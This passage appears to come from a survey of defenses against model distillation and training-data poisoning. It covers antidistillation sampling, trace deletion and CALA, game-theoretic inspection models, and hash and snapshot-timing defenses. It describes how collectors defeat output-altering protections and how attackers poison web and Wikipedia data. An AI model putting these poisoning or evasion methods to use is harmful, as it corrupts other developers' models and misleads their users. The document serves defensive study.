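Here p is the probability that the stand-in gives to v. If Δ(v) is positive, learning from that token makes the stand-in worse at the task. Computing this directly would take a separate training step and a full test for each of the many thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, and then again for the next word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a very small step, Δ(v)/η equals the inner product of two gradients:

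⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(v | x; θ)⟩.

Because an inner product is the same in either order, the provider can damage the stand-in model once and see which tokens it becomes more likely to produce, instead of training it on each token and measuring the damage.

1. Before any text is written, compute g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which the stand-in's loss rises fastest, and save a second copy of the stand-in moved slightly that way, with parameters θ + εg.
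2. For each new token, run both copies on the text so far and compare their probabilities:

   Δ̂(v) = [log p(v | x; θ + εg) − log p(v | x; θ)] / ε.

3. Pick the next token with probability proportional to

   exp(log p_T(v | x)/τ + λΔ̂(v)),

   where p_T is the teacher's own probability and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

The weight λ sets how much quality the provider gives up for protection. With λ = 0, the teacher writes normally. Suppose that τ = 1 and the teacher gives word A a probability of 60% and word B 40%. If λΔ̂ is 0 for A and 0.7 for B, B's value before normalization doubles from 0.40 to about 0.81, and its final probability is 57%. Both words are reasonable choices, so a reader may not notice. A nonsense word with a one-in-a-million chance would still almost never appear after such a doubling. But the boost grows exponentially with λ, so a large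 enough λ would make nonsense words appear in the output.

The experiments used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student, so they didn't assume that the provider had guessed the collector's model. The baseline was raising the temperature, which also makes a teacher's text worse for training. Raising it enough to push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation cut the teacher's own accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling could do the same to the student while the teacher still scored 70%.

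### Traces that a filter can catch

Accuracy measures only final answers, and the reasoning before a correct answer can be garbled. In one sample from Savani and colleagues, the teacher model was given a problem about a painter's sales. In its reasoning, it repeated the word "fiber" several times and explained that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other, then solved the problem correctly. At that setting, it solved 70.8% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a milder setting, where it solved 82%, its reasoning was almost normal, with a few oddities such as calling the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty".

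In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, traces from antidistillation sampling had about 600 repeated tokens and about 59% of a trace carried no meaning. A collector can filter out such text with a simple program, or repeat the question until it gets a better answer. When the researchers asked each question four times and filtered out repetition, the student model improved.

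The visibility of the damage depends on λ. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the mildest setting that Hartman and colleagues tried barely changed another language model's rating of the traces, which fell from 4.62 to 4.44. On GSM8K, the same setting cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, far below the range in which Savani and colleagues got their best results, so Hartman and colleagues' figures describe a poorly tuned version of the method.

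Hartman and colleagues instead let the teacher finish its trace and then delete sentences from it. They target sentences that guide much of what follows, such as a plan or a remark like "Wait, I made a mistake". They find these by measuring which earlier sentences repeatedly receive the teacher's attention, and remove up to k of them, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks. Students trained on the shortened traces did worse, and their performance fell further as more sentences were removed.

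The teacher's accuracy doesn't change, but only because the answer was written before the deletions were made. The explanation gets worse. With 30 deletions, its rating fell from 4.62 to 2.56 on MATH and from 4.89 to 1.06 on GSM8K, where the shorter traces had little text left. The deletions also raised perplexity to 2.75 times its normal level on MATH, while antidistillation sampling never raised it above 1.07 times. A collector who filters by perplexity would therefore catch the deletions more easily than antidistillation sampling, the method they were meant to improve on.

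### More natural variants

Ding and colleagues had already tried to keep all the information in October 2025. They noticed that a student learns most from tokens it finds unlikely, and that in reasoning traces many of these are filler such as "Hmm" and "Wait". If the student gives the correct token y a probability p_y, the squared size of the training signal at that point is

Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p_y,

which approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. Removing the filler takes away a large part of the signal and costs a reader almost nothing.

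The second change puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a result and then prove it. But a language model has to produce the conclusion before working it out, which is much harder. A small model makes both changes, which adds about 4% to the computation.

A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 54.17% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training on the original traces, and 46.88% after training on the rewritten ones. The difference is about two of that year's 30 questions. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. But because the rewritten traces leave out nothing important, a collector could have a language model put the steps back in order.

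In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026), Dao, Nguyen and colleagues moved the work from when the teacher writes its answers to an earlier training stage. They add a small network, called CALA, on top of the teacher and train it to shift probability between words that are already likely, guided by a stand-in student. The training also keeps the text close to what the teacher would have written. The stand-in is not needed once the teacher is in service. A batch of answers took 25.8 seconds from the plain teacher, 31.5 with CALA and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling.

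CALA's traces were also more fluent. When the teacher scored about 79–80% on GSM8K, the student trained on CALA's traces scored 47.7%, compared with 50.8% under antidistillation sampling. The researchers then used the student's original model to discard the 20% of traces with the highest perplexity before training. These figures come from single runs.

| Teacher accuracy | Student, CALA | Student, CALA, after filtering | Student, antidistillation sampling | Student, antidistillation sampling, after filtering |
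|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 90% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| about 84% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| about 79% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| about 65% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

A basic filter that required no knowledge of how CALA works helped student models trained on CALA's traces more than those trained on the other method's traces. In the last two rows, filtering reversed the order of the two methods. Dao and colleagues didn't test a collector who has another model rewrite the traces.

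### Reinforcement learning after distillation

All of these experiments tested the student straight after distillation. A company that wants a strong model would keep training the student, usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri and colleagues added this step and found that it removed much of the protection.

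In one experiment, a student model with half a billion parameters was trained on traces from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered traces made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, students trained on the two milder versions scored almost the same as one trained on clean traces, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, and it made the teacher too inaccurate to be worth distilling or selling.

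The likely reason is that distillation and reinforcement learning do different jobs. Distillation gives a student more approaches, many of which it can't yet use reliably, and reinforcement learning picks out those that work. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical case, altered traces halve p, the student's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 4% to 2%. The student would score half as well on an ordinary test. But over 100 attempts, its chance of producing at least one correct solution for reinforcement learning to build on would fall only from 98% to 87%.

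Javaheri and colleagues also tested summaries, the defence that providers actually use. They gave a weak model the summary and the final answer and had it write a plausible full trace, which didn't need to match the hidden original. A student trained on these reconstructions did worse at first than one trained on full traces, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. The approach also worked with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden traces the researchers had extracted for comparison.

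The experiments covered only mathematics and student models with up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than anything a major lab would train. Altered outputs might do more lasting harm in subjects such as legal writing, where no program can check the answers. But a collector can ask the teacher model to check them. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, in effect as a reward model. Altering Claude's reasoning would not have prevented that unless the changes also affected the grades.

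### The cost to honest users

A provider that alters everyone's answers makes its product worse for users who have done nothing wrong. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss of accuracy is more than a company would accept, and the effect of that much alteration didn't survive reinforcement learning. Accuracy also understates the loss for anyone who reads the reasoning to check an answer or learn from it. In an audit of GSM8K traces at similar teacher accuracy, Dao and colleagues judged the reasoning strictly valid in 36 of 50 cases with CALA and 31 of 50 with antidistillation sampling. The difference could be chance, but more than a quarter of the traces failed the audit with either method.

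Summaries are less harmful because they shorten the reasoning without deliberately spoiling it. They also prevent passwords and other secrets in a hidden trace from reaching the customer, so providers have a reason to keep using summaries even if they do little to stop distillation.

Altering only suspicious customers' answers spares most people, but its fairness depends on the detector's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a harvester, and that a detector catches 90% of harvesters and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 harvesters and 4,995 honest accounts, so about 85% of the accounts receiving altered answers would be honest. A provider could do better by looking at groups of accounts together. An honest programmer who is flagged might get worse code for weeks and blame the model.

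Even a correctly identified account can also serve honest users. Resellers mix harvesting with other customers' requests, and they often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies whose staff may still be using them. When Moonshot passes a user's question to Claude, the user receives Claude's answer. Anthropic found that many of the relayed conversations came through services popular in the United States and Europe. Planting a false statement in those answers could mislead people who have no part in distillation, whereas a less detailed but correct answer would do less harm.

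Refusing to answer in a few sensitive fields avoids some of these problems. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated an attempt to copy that skill. Refusals also deny help to honest security researchers, but those researchers can see that the model has refused and look elsewhere, whereas someone who receives a silently altered answer has no reason to.

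## Game theory models of an adversary who knows the collection rules

When an AI company tries to stop competitors from distilling its model by harvesting its answers, each side chooses its next move by guessing what the other will do. Game theory describes such situations by listing the players, the moves open to each, the order of the moves, what each player knows, and what each gains or loses from every combination of moves. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own move.

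A collector who uses a game theory model predicts how the source will react, instead of assuming that all data come from one fixed distribution. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that ordinary methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

### A spammer who knows the filter

Dalvi and colleagues' two players are a spam filter, called Classifier, and a spammer, called Adversary. Classifier moves first and learns from emails that no spammer has altered. It gives each word a score,

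ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | ordinary mail)],

and blocks an email if the total is above a threshold. Adversary knows every score and looks for the cheapest changes that bring a spam email below the threshold. It makes them only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth.

Classifier then moves again. It can work out how Adversary would rewrite any message, a rule written A(x). When an email x′ arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that Adversary would have turned into x′:

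P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′.

Each player maximises its expected payoff. The classifier's payoff rises with correct decisions and falls with mistakes, and blocking an ordinary email lowers it at least ten times as much as letting spam through.

The researchers tried this on a collection from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter designed for the additions missed 93. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and a filter designed for the swaps missed 164. These are best-case results for the designed filters, because the researchers tested them against exactly the spammer they were built for.

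The model also assumes that the spammer knows the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied a spammer who has to learn about the filter by probing it, and found efficient ways to do this when the filter adds up word scores, as this one does. A spammer can therefore come close to perfect knowledge with some effort.

The assumption of untouched training data is a bigger limitation for a collector. In the basic game, the spammer moves only after the filter has learned, so the game covers only evasion. Dalvi and colleagues partly removed this limitation by repeating the game, using each round's altered emails as training data for the next. The two players never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words typical of ordinary mail, so the retrained filter learned to treat them as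 signs of spam. The spammer then dropped those words, the next filter saw them only in ordinary mail, and the spammer could use them again.

### A filter that commits first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models a developer who designs a spam filter by anticipating how senders will respond to it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. Here the leader is the developer, who chooses the filter's weights w, and the follower is everyone who sends email, treated as one player, who then changes the emails. The developer wants few errors and a simple filter, and the sender wants low spam scores without changing the messages much.

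The developer has to choose the weights that do best after the sender's best reply, so each candidate filter requires solving the sender's problem first. Such two-level problems are hard in general, but in one simple case the reply has a formula. Suppose the sender's cost for an email x, a list of numbers describing its words, is the score of the altered version x′ plus a charge for the change:

w·x′ + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

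Here ρ sets the size of the penalty for changing the email. Setting the derivative to zero gives x′ = x − w/ρ, which lowers the email's score by ‖w‖²/ρ. The score drops by 16/ρ if the filter puts a weight of 4 on a single word, but by only 4/ρ if it puts a weight of 1 on each of four words. The developer therefore has a reason to spread the weight over many clues, even if one of them predicts very well in the training data.

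Brückner and Scheffer had earlier modelled the developer and the adversary as moving at the same time. The equilibrium of that game protects the developer only if it is unique, the adversary also plays it, and the adversary knows nothing about the chosen filter. A spammer can break the last condition by sending test messages to his own account.

They tested the models on four collections of real email, training on the oldest messages and testing on later ones. The best Stackelberg filter significantly beat logistic regression, an ordinary method, in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. Against the simultaneous-move filter it won 16 and lost 14, so allowing for an adversary mattered far more than who moved first. Most methods did about equally well on the collection covering the shortest period, probably because the spammers had little time to change anything. Real email is better evidence than a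 simulated spammer, but the spammers were responding to the filters of their day, not the ones being tested.

### Strategic classification

People can also change their data to suit a published rule without breaking any law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with unread books.

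In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant sees f and may change the input from x to Δ(x) at a cost c. Jury wants its decisions to match the correct answer h for the original input, so it maximises the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x). Contestant maximises the average of

f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes an input only if that costs less than 2.

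As an invented example, suppose the school wants exactly the children from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. Parents will then buy up to 49 books to get a child in. If the school requires 51 books, homes with as few as 2 can reach that number. If it requires 100, parents with 51 books will buy the other 49, but parents with 50 would need one more than they are willing to buy. The school then admits the right children, but many of their parents have to buy books they don't need.

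Hardt and colleagues' main result is that Jury can efficiently learn a rule whose accuracy is arbitrarily close to the best possible when costs are what they call separable. Such costs have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, as the price of the books does. With general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can take more than polynomial time, unless two classes of problems (P and PLS) are the same. These hardness results concern the worst cases, and a particular school or bank may face an easier one.

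Organisations often keep their classifiers secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable because the rule may leak, outsiders can often infer it from its decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure. They accept that in some cases only secrecy will give good results. In their model, the Jury, which designs the classifier, learns from honest examples. Suppose a school judges applicants by the number of books in their homes, and its only records come from parents who had already bought books to improve their children's chances. The school would first have to work out how many books each home had before those purchases.

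### Retraining on data that the model has changed

The alternating spam filter raises a more general question about when retraining settles down. Perdomo and colleagues addressed it in 2020 with a framework called performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data that its developer collects next. The developer releases a model with parameters θ, the population responds, and the new data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. The developer wants a low performative risk, which is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

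PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

In practice, the developer retrains on the latest data:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its deployment gives the same model. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) summarises the main result as necessary and sufficient conditions under which retraining reaches a stable model with near-minimal loss. Roughly, the population must not react too strongly to small changes in the model.

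Whether retraining settles on a stable estimate depends on how strongly the adversary reacts. In an invented example, a spam filter estimates the average number of links in a spam email, θ, and spammers use fewer links when the estimate is high. If they respond with an average of 10 − 0.5θ links, retraining moves the estimate from 10 to 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on towards 6.67. If they respond with 20 − 1.5θ, the estimate moves from 10 to 5, 12.5, 1.25 and 18.1, then alternates between 0 and 20 indefinitely. For a response of a + bθ, the estimate settles only if b is between −1 and 1.

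*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) introduces methods that train on combinations of datasets from earlier snapshots. These methods settle in a wider class of problems than methods that use only the latest dataset. In the example, training on equal parts of the last two datasets gradually brings even the second filter to 8.

A stable model can still perform poorly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause while its performative risk is as high as possible. If whatever default rate a bank predicts for a group of borrowers comes true, a prediction of 50% is correct on average but doesn't help the bank tell who will default, whereas a prediction of 0% is correct for every borrower.

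Two of the framework's assumptions fit an informed adversary poorly. It assumes that the data change smoothly with the model, while strategic classification starts from what people want and allows sudden jumps. If the school raises its bar from 100 books to 101, a home with 51 books stops buying altogether. The framework also assumes that the data depend only on the model in use. The fraudster who saves a trick until the bank has stopped gathering data is responding to the collection, so the bank's retraining could settle on a stable model trained without any examples of the trick.

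### An inspection game for incoming data

Inspection games model collection more directly. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules. Researchers have used them to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers games in which the inspected party manipulates the data to hide what it has done.

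Suppose that a collector receives training data in batches and can check each one or accept it unseen, while an adversary decides whether to poison it. A check always finds poison. These payoffs are invented:

| | Poisoned batch | Clean batch |
|---|---|---|
| Collector checks | Collector pays 1, adversary loses 6 | Collector pays 1, adversary gets 0 |
| Collector doesn't check | Collector pays 10, adversary gains 4 | Both get 0 |

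In equilibrium, both sides have to act at random. If the collector never checks, the adversary always poisons the data, which makes checking worthwhile. If the collector always checks, the adversary stops, and the checks become a waste of money.

Let p be the share of batches that the collector checks and q the share that the adversary poisons. The adversary is willing to mix only if poisoning is worth exactly as much as leaving the batch clean:

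4(1 − p) − 6p = 0, so p = 40%.

The collector is willing to mix only if checking costs as much as not checking:

1 = 10q, so q = 10%.

The collector then loses an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 1 per batch. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so if poison became twice as harmful to the collector, the collector would still check 40% of batches, but the adversary would poison only 5%.

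Now suppose the adversary can predict which batches the collector will check, for example because the collector always checks the first 40 of every 100. The adversary poisons the other 60, and the average loss rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4.

The collector does best if it can commit to checking slightly more than 40% of batches at random. If it checks 41%, the adversary's average payoff from poisoning is 4 × 0.59 − 6 × 0.41 = −0.10, so the adversary stops. The collector's only loss then comes from the checks themselves.

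| Collector's policy | Batches poisoned | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 10 |
| 40% checked, adversary can predict which | 60% | 6.4 |
| All checked | 0% | 1 |
| Equilibrium without commitment, 40% checked | 10% | 1 |
| Commitment to 41%, chosen at random | 0% | 0.41 |

The announcement works only if the collector can't easily go back on it, for instance because a law or a contract requires the checks. Otherwise, once the poisoning stops, the checks find nothing, and the collector could save 0.41 per batch by quietly dropping them. An adversary who expects this will start poisoning again.

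### What to announce and what to hide

In this game, the collector can publish the rate of checking but must keep secret which batches it checks. Publishing the rate can help. If the collector checks 41% of batches but the adversary believes the rate is 20%, the adversary expects to profit from poisoning, and the average cost rises to 0.41 + 0.59 × 10 = 6.31. Keeping the rate secret would save money only if the adversary overestimated it.

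The choice of batches is also easier to keep secret than a classifier. The collector can draw the batches at random after they arrive, so the choice can't leak before the adversary has to decide. Similarly, a defender who uses decoys can announce how many there are without revealing where they are.

The checking rate has to exceed 40% in every group of batches that the adversary can recognise, not just on average. Suppose that half of the batches come from new suppliers, and the collector checks 60% of those but only 20% of the batches from familiar suppliers. The average is still 40%, but an adversary who has become a familiar supplier poisons every batch. If all the familiar suppliers do the same, the collector's average loss is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.4.

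A limited number of checks creates another problem if the adversary can see when the collector uses them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has m inspections to spread over n periods. Suppose there are three periods and one inspection, and the adversary wants to cheat once, gaining 1 if missed and losing 1 if caught. If the inspector chooses each period with equal probability, the adversary can wait for the inspection and cheat afterwards, which is possible two times out of three and gives an average gain of 2/3. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/3 if the inspection is still unused, and otherwise in the third. The inspection then falls in the last period half the time, which lowers the adversary's average gain to 1/2.

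In von Stengel's game, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on whether earlier violations went unnoticed. This matters for a data collector, who normally can't know whether the batches it accepted without checking contained poisoned data. Von Stengel also finds that an inspector does better if it can commit to a random inspection schedule, because the inspected party then follows the rules as long as any inspections remain.

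### Designing the classifier and the checks together

In the inspection game, the adversary's gain is fixed at 4, but a collector partly controls that gain. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, combine inspection with control over the gain in a model where a firm publishes a scoring rule and, for each piece of information that applicants could fake, a rate of random checks. Applicants see both before deciding whether to fake something, improve honestly or give up. The firm wants to make correct decisions while keeping the cost of checking low.

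In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a real credential, which lowers the applicant's utility by 0.6, or falsely report more assets, which lowers it by 0.2. The applicant's utility is 2 lower if caught than if accepted. If the lender checks 5% of asset reports, lying lowers utility by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it checks 40%, lying lowers utility by 0.2 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

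The general rule is that people stop faking when

p × Δ ≥ D,

where p is now the chance of detection, Δ the difference between success and being caught, and D what faking would earn without checks. The invented batches follow the same rule, with Δ = 4 + 6 = 10 and D = 4, which again gives 40%.

The more weight the lender's scoring rule gives to reported assets, the more an applicant gains by inflating them. Without checks, the lender has to give this useful information little or no weight because it is easy to fake. With checks, the lender can use it again. Similarly, if a collector of training data gives a source extra weight because its text is good, an attacker gains more by poisoning that source, so the collector should check it more often.

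Choosing the rates is straightforward when each person can fake only one thing. It becomes computationally hard when people can fake several overlapping things and the firm has a fixed limit on checks. If the firm can instead pay for each additional check, the problem becomes manageable again.

### When the assumptions fail

All these results assume that the collector knows what the adversary wants. In the batch game, the collector must check at least G/(G + L) of batches, where G is the adversary's gain from undetected poison and L is its loss when caught. If the collector thinks G is 4 and checks 41% of batches, but G is really 9, the required rate is 60% and the collector loses 6.31 per batch. Checking 61% would have reduced that loss to 0.61. Checking too little is much worse than checking too much, so an uncertain collector should check more than its best estimate suggests.

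A collector can also learn from its checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti calculate how much a firm loses over T decisions, compared with one that knew people's incentives from the start. The loss grows in proportion to √T if incentives vary smoothly and people can fake only one thing, and to T^(2/3) if many people have exactly the same incentive. In both cases, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. But the calculation assumes that people respond to each announced policy, and a patient adversary might behave well while the collector is learning.

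Real checks miss some poison. If a check finds poison with probability d and the collector checks a share p of batches, it needs pd > 40% to stop the adversary. With d = 80%, it has to check more than half of the batches. If d is below 40%, even checking every batch won't be enough. At d = 30%, for example, checking everything lowers the collector's average loss from 10 to 8, but the adversary still poisons every batch. Detection rates this low may be realistic for subtle poison, such as a few hundred ordinary-looking documents in a huge dataset.

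Checks can also flag clean data. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspectors who announce their procedure and sometimes raise false alarms. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side still follows the rules. But if a committed collector has stopped all poisoning, every alarm is false. With 41% of batches checked and a false alarm rate of 5%, the collector would wrongly reject about 2% of honest batches.

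The adversary also has to lose something when caught. If L falls from 6 to 1, the required checking rate rises from 40% to 80%, and if L is zero, only checking everything removes the gain. Many adversaries in earlier sections are close to this case, because an anonymous commenter or a reseller with thousands of spare accounts loses almost nothing when one account is blocked. A collector might have more success with paid annotators or data suppliers, who have contracts and reputations to lose.

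Where possible, raising the penalty is a less expensive alternative to checking more often. With L = 36, a checking rate just above 10% would be enough to deter faking. But an honest supplier would also lose 36 after a false alarm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts everyone's interests prefers milder penalties and more checks. They also find that total welfare is highest when checks are just frequent enough to stop the faking, since further checks only add costs and false accusations.

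Real adversaries don't always weigh their options the way game theory models assume. In the Tularosa study, testers who were warned about decoys set off more decoy alerts than those who weren't, although a perfectly rational attacker would have used the warning to avoid decoys. An adversary may also misjudge the odds or not believe the announcement. Some have aims that a fraudster's payoff table would not include, and may carry on even when they expect to be caught. Poison Fountain, for example, wants to damage AI models.

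A collector usually faces many adversaries at once. Suppose 5% of batches come from people who will poison their data however often it is checked, and the rest respond to incentives as before. If the collector checks 41% of batches, the average cost is 0.41 + 0.05 × 0.59 × 10, or about 0.71. Extra checks would cost more than they save unless those people supplied more than 10% of the batches. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar result for applicants who differ in how much they would lose if caught. The best single rate of checking deters some applicants but not others, so the faking that remains doesn't mean the checks have failed.

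## Making data collection harder to predict and alter

Random checks deter only adversaries who have something to lose. A collector can also change how it gathers data, so that nobody can swap a file after it is inspected and outsiders can't predict when it will be copied. These measures work even against anonymous adversaries, and some of them, such as hashes, don't require anyone to recognise poisoned data. That is a big advantage because poisoned data may be very difficult to detect in a large training set, according to NIST's attack taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025).

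### Hashes

Split-view poisoning relies on the gap, often of years, between the day someone inspects a picture and the day a developer downloads it. The developer can detect whether the picture changed in that time by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the file, with the hash recorded at inspection. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

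Whoever compiles the list calculates h = H(x) for each picture x and publishes h beside the address. A developer who later receives a picture x′ from that address keeps it only if

H(x′) = h.

An attacker who has bought the domain can still send any picture, but the developer's program discards everything except the original, byte for byte.

Websites often change their image files for ordinary reasons, such as to shrink or crop a photograph, save it in another format or replace it with a sharper version. A person still sees the same photograph, but even a one-bit change to the file changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues measured how many hashes still matched in CC-3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A developer who required matching hashes would have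 discarded the other 1.8 million. Almost all of these were probably harmless, because the researchers searched CC-3M for signs of an attack and found no malicious domain.

A perceptual hash is designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, so it would save many slightly changed pictures. But an attacker can exploit that tolerance by adjusting a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

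A hash also protects a picture only after someone calculates it. Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original files, according to Carlini and colleagues, so the hashes its makers added later may have been calculated from pictures that had already changed.

### Which collections and programs check

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections in their study about the attack and suggested using SHA-256 hashes. The table shows the status as of the paper's last revision.

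| Collection | Hashes of the pictures |
|---|---|
| PubFig, FaceScrub | Already had them |
| CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes only |
| VGG Face | None |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC (released after the warning) | None |

Published hashes help only if the download program checks files against them. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, and found only one script per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a second program.

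Most people download the larger collections with the free program img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to it that rejects pictures with the wrong hash. PyPI's documentation page for *img2dataset* 1.47.0 lists that option as off by default. The program calculates and stores a SHA-256 hash for every picture, but doesn't compare it with anything unless the user asks. The page recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good.

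The stored hashes let a developer run the comparison later without downloading everything again, as long as the list uses the same kind of hash. The saved pictures would not work for this, because the program normally resizes them first.

Developers understandably leave the check off, because using it on a collection like CC-3M means losing most of the pictures to protect against an attack that nobody has been caught making. The check is easier to justify for someone training a filter for unsafe images, since Carlini and colleagues fooled such a filter in 90% of their attempts. Reviewers of their paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them.

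### Keeping one copy

A collector can store the pictures and distribute the stored files, so that users don't have to download them again from the original sites. An attacker then gains nothing by buying a domain after the collection date. Common Crawl already distributes stored copies of web pages, but Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most large picture collections because of cost, privacy and copyright.

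Cost is the smallest of these obstacles for a well-funded developer. According to PyPI's page, ten machines downloaded 5.8 billion pictures from LAION-5B in a week, filling 240 terabytes. A developer who keeps such a copy and reuses it for later models is exposed to swapped pictures once instead of with every new download. The legal problems come from sharing the copy with others.

Storage also preserves any poison that was online when the crawler came.

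### Random order and delayed release

Someone who wants a false sentence in a Wikipedia snapshot has to know roughly when the snapshot program will reach the article. Wikipedia could make that time unpredictable by copying its articles in random order. The attacker would then have to keep the false sentence online for the whole run to be sure that the snapshot included it.

If volunteers take an average time Δ to remove vandalism, and the run lasts T, a single edit made at a random moment is online when the program arrives with a probability of about

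Δ/T.

Carlini and colleagues put Δ at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia. With a run of 24 hours, the edit gets in about 10% of the time, so the defence protects nearly 90% of articles. Their estimate for the existing system is lower, at 6.5%, but it used bounds on the copying times that were unfavourable to the attacker. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who edits an article an hour before the program copies it. About 32% of the edits that volunteers undo last longer than an hour, so they would still be there to be copied.

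The attacker can also put the sentence back. Four edits in a row, each lasting 2.5 hours, would cover ten of the 24 hours, so they would succeed about 42% of the time. Wikipedia can block an account that does this, but the attacker may have others.

Wikipedia could instead hold back each copy of its articles and correct it before release. If a volunteer removes a false sentence from the live page during the waiting period, Wikipedia removes it from the copy too. Only trusted volunteers' changes should be applied to the copy, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true sentences. Of the bad edits that volunteers eventually undo, about half are gone within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many in the copy. A day's delay makes almost no difference to developers, because they usually train on text that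 is months old.

Both methods depend on somebody noticing the edit. They do little for neglected articles, languages with few volunteers, or changes subtle enough to read as improvements. They also don't help with ordinary websites, where the attacker may be the owner and can leave a false page up all year, so the timing of the crawl doesn't matter.

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. In May 2025, NSA's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, still described Wikipedia's snapshots as taken twice a month at known times. It recommended both randomizing the order and adding a delay. There is no public sign that Wikipedia has adopted either.

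### Comparing copies from different addresses

A collector can check for cloaking by fetching the same page twice, once under the crawler's own name and once with a normal browser on a home or office connection, and looking for large differences in the text.

Pages that haven't been tampered with also differ between visits. News sites change their headlines, shops show local prices, and many pages carry different advertisements each time. A collector therefore has to compare the main text and allow for some variation. Poison Fountain should be easy to catch this way because its feed sends a complete article or program unrelated to the real page. But if a site altered one number in a long page, the change could look like a routine update.

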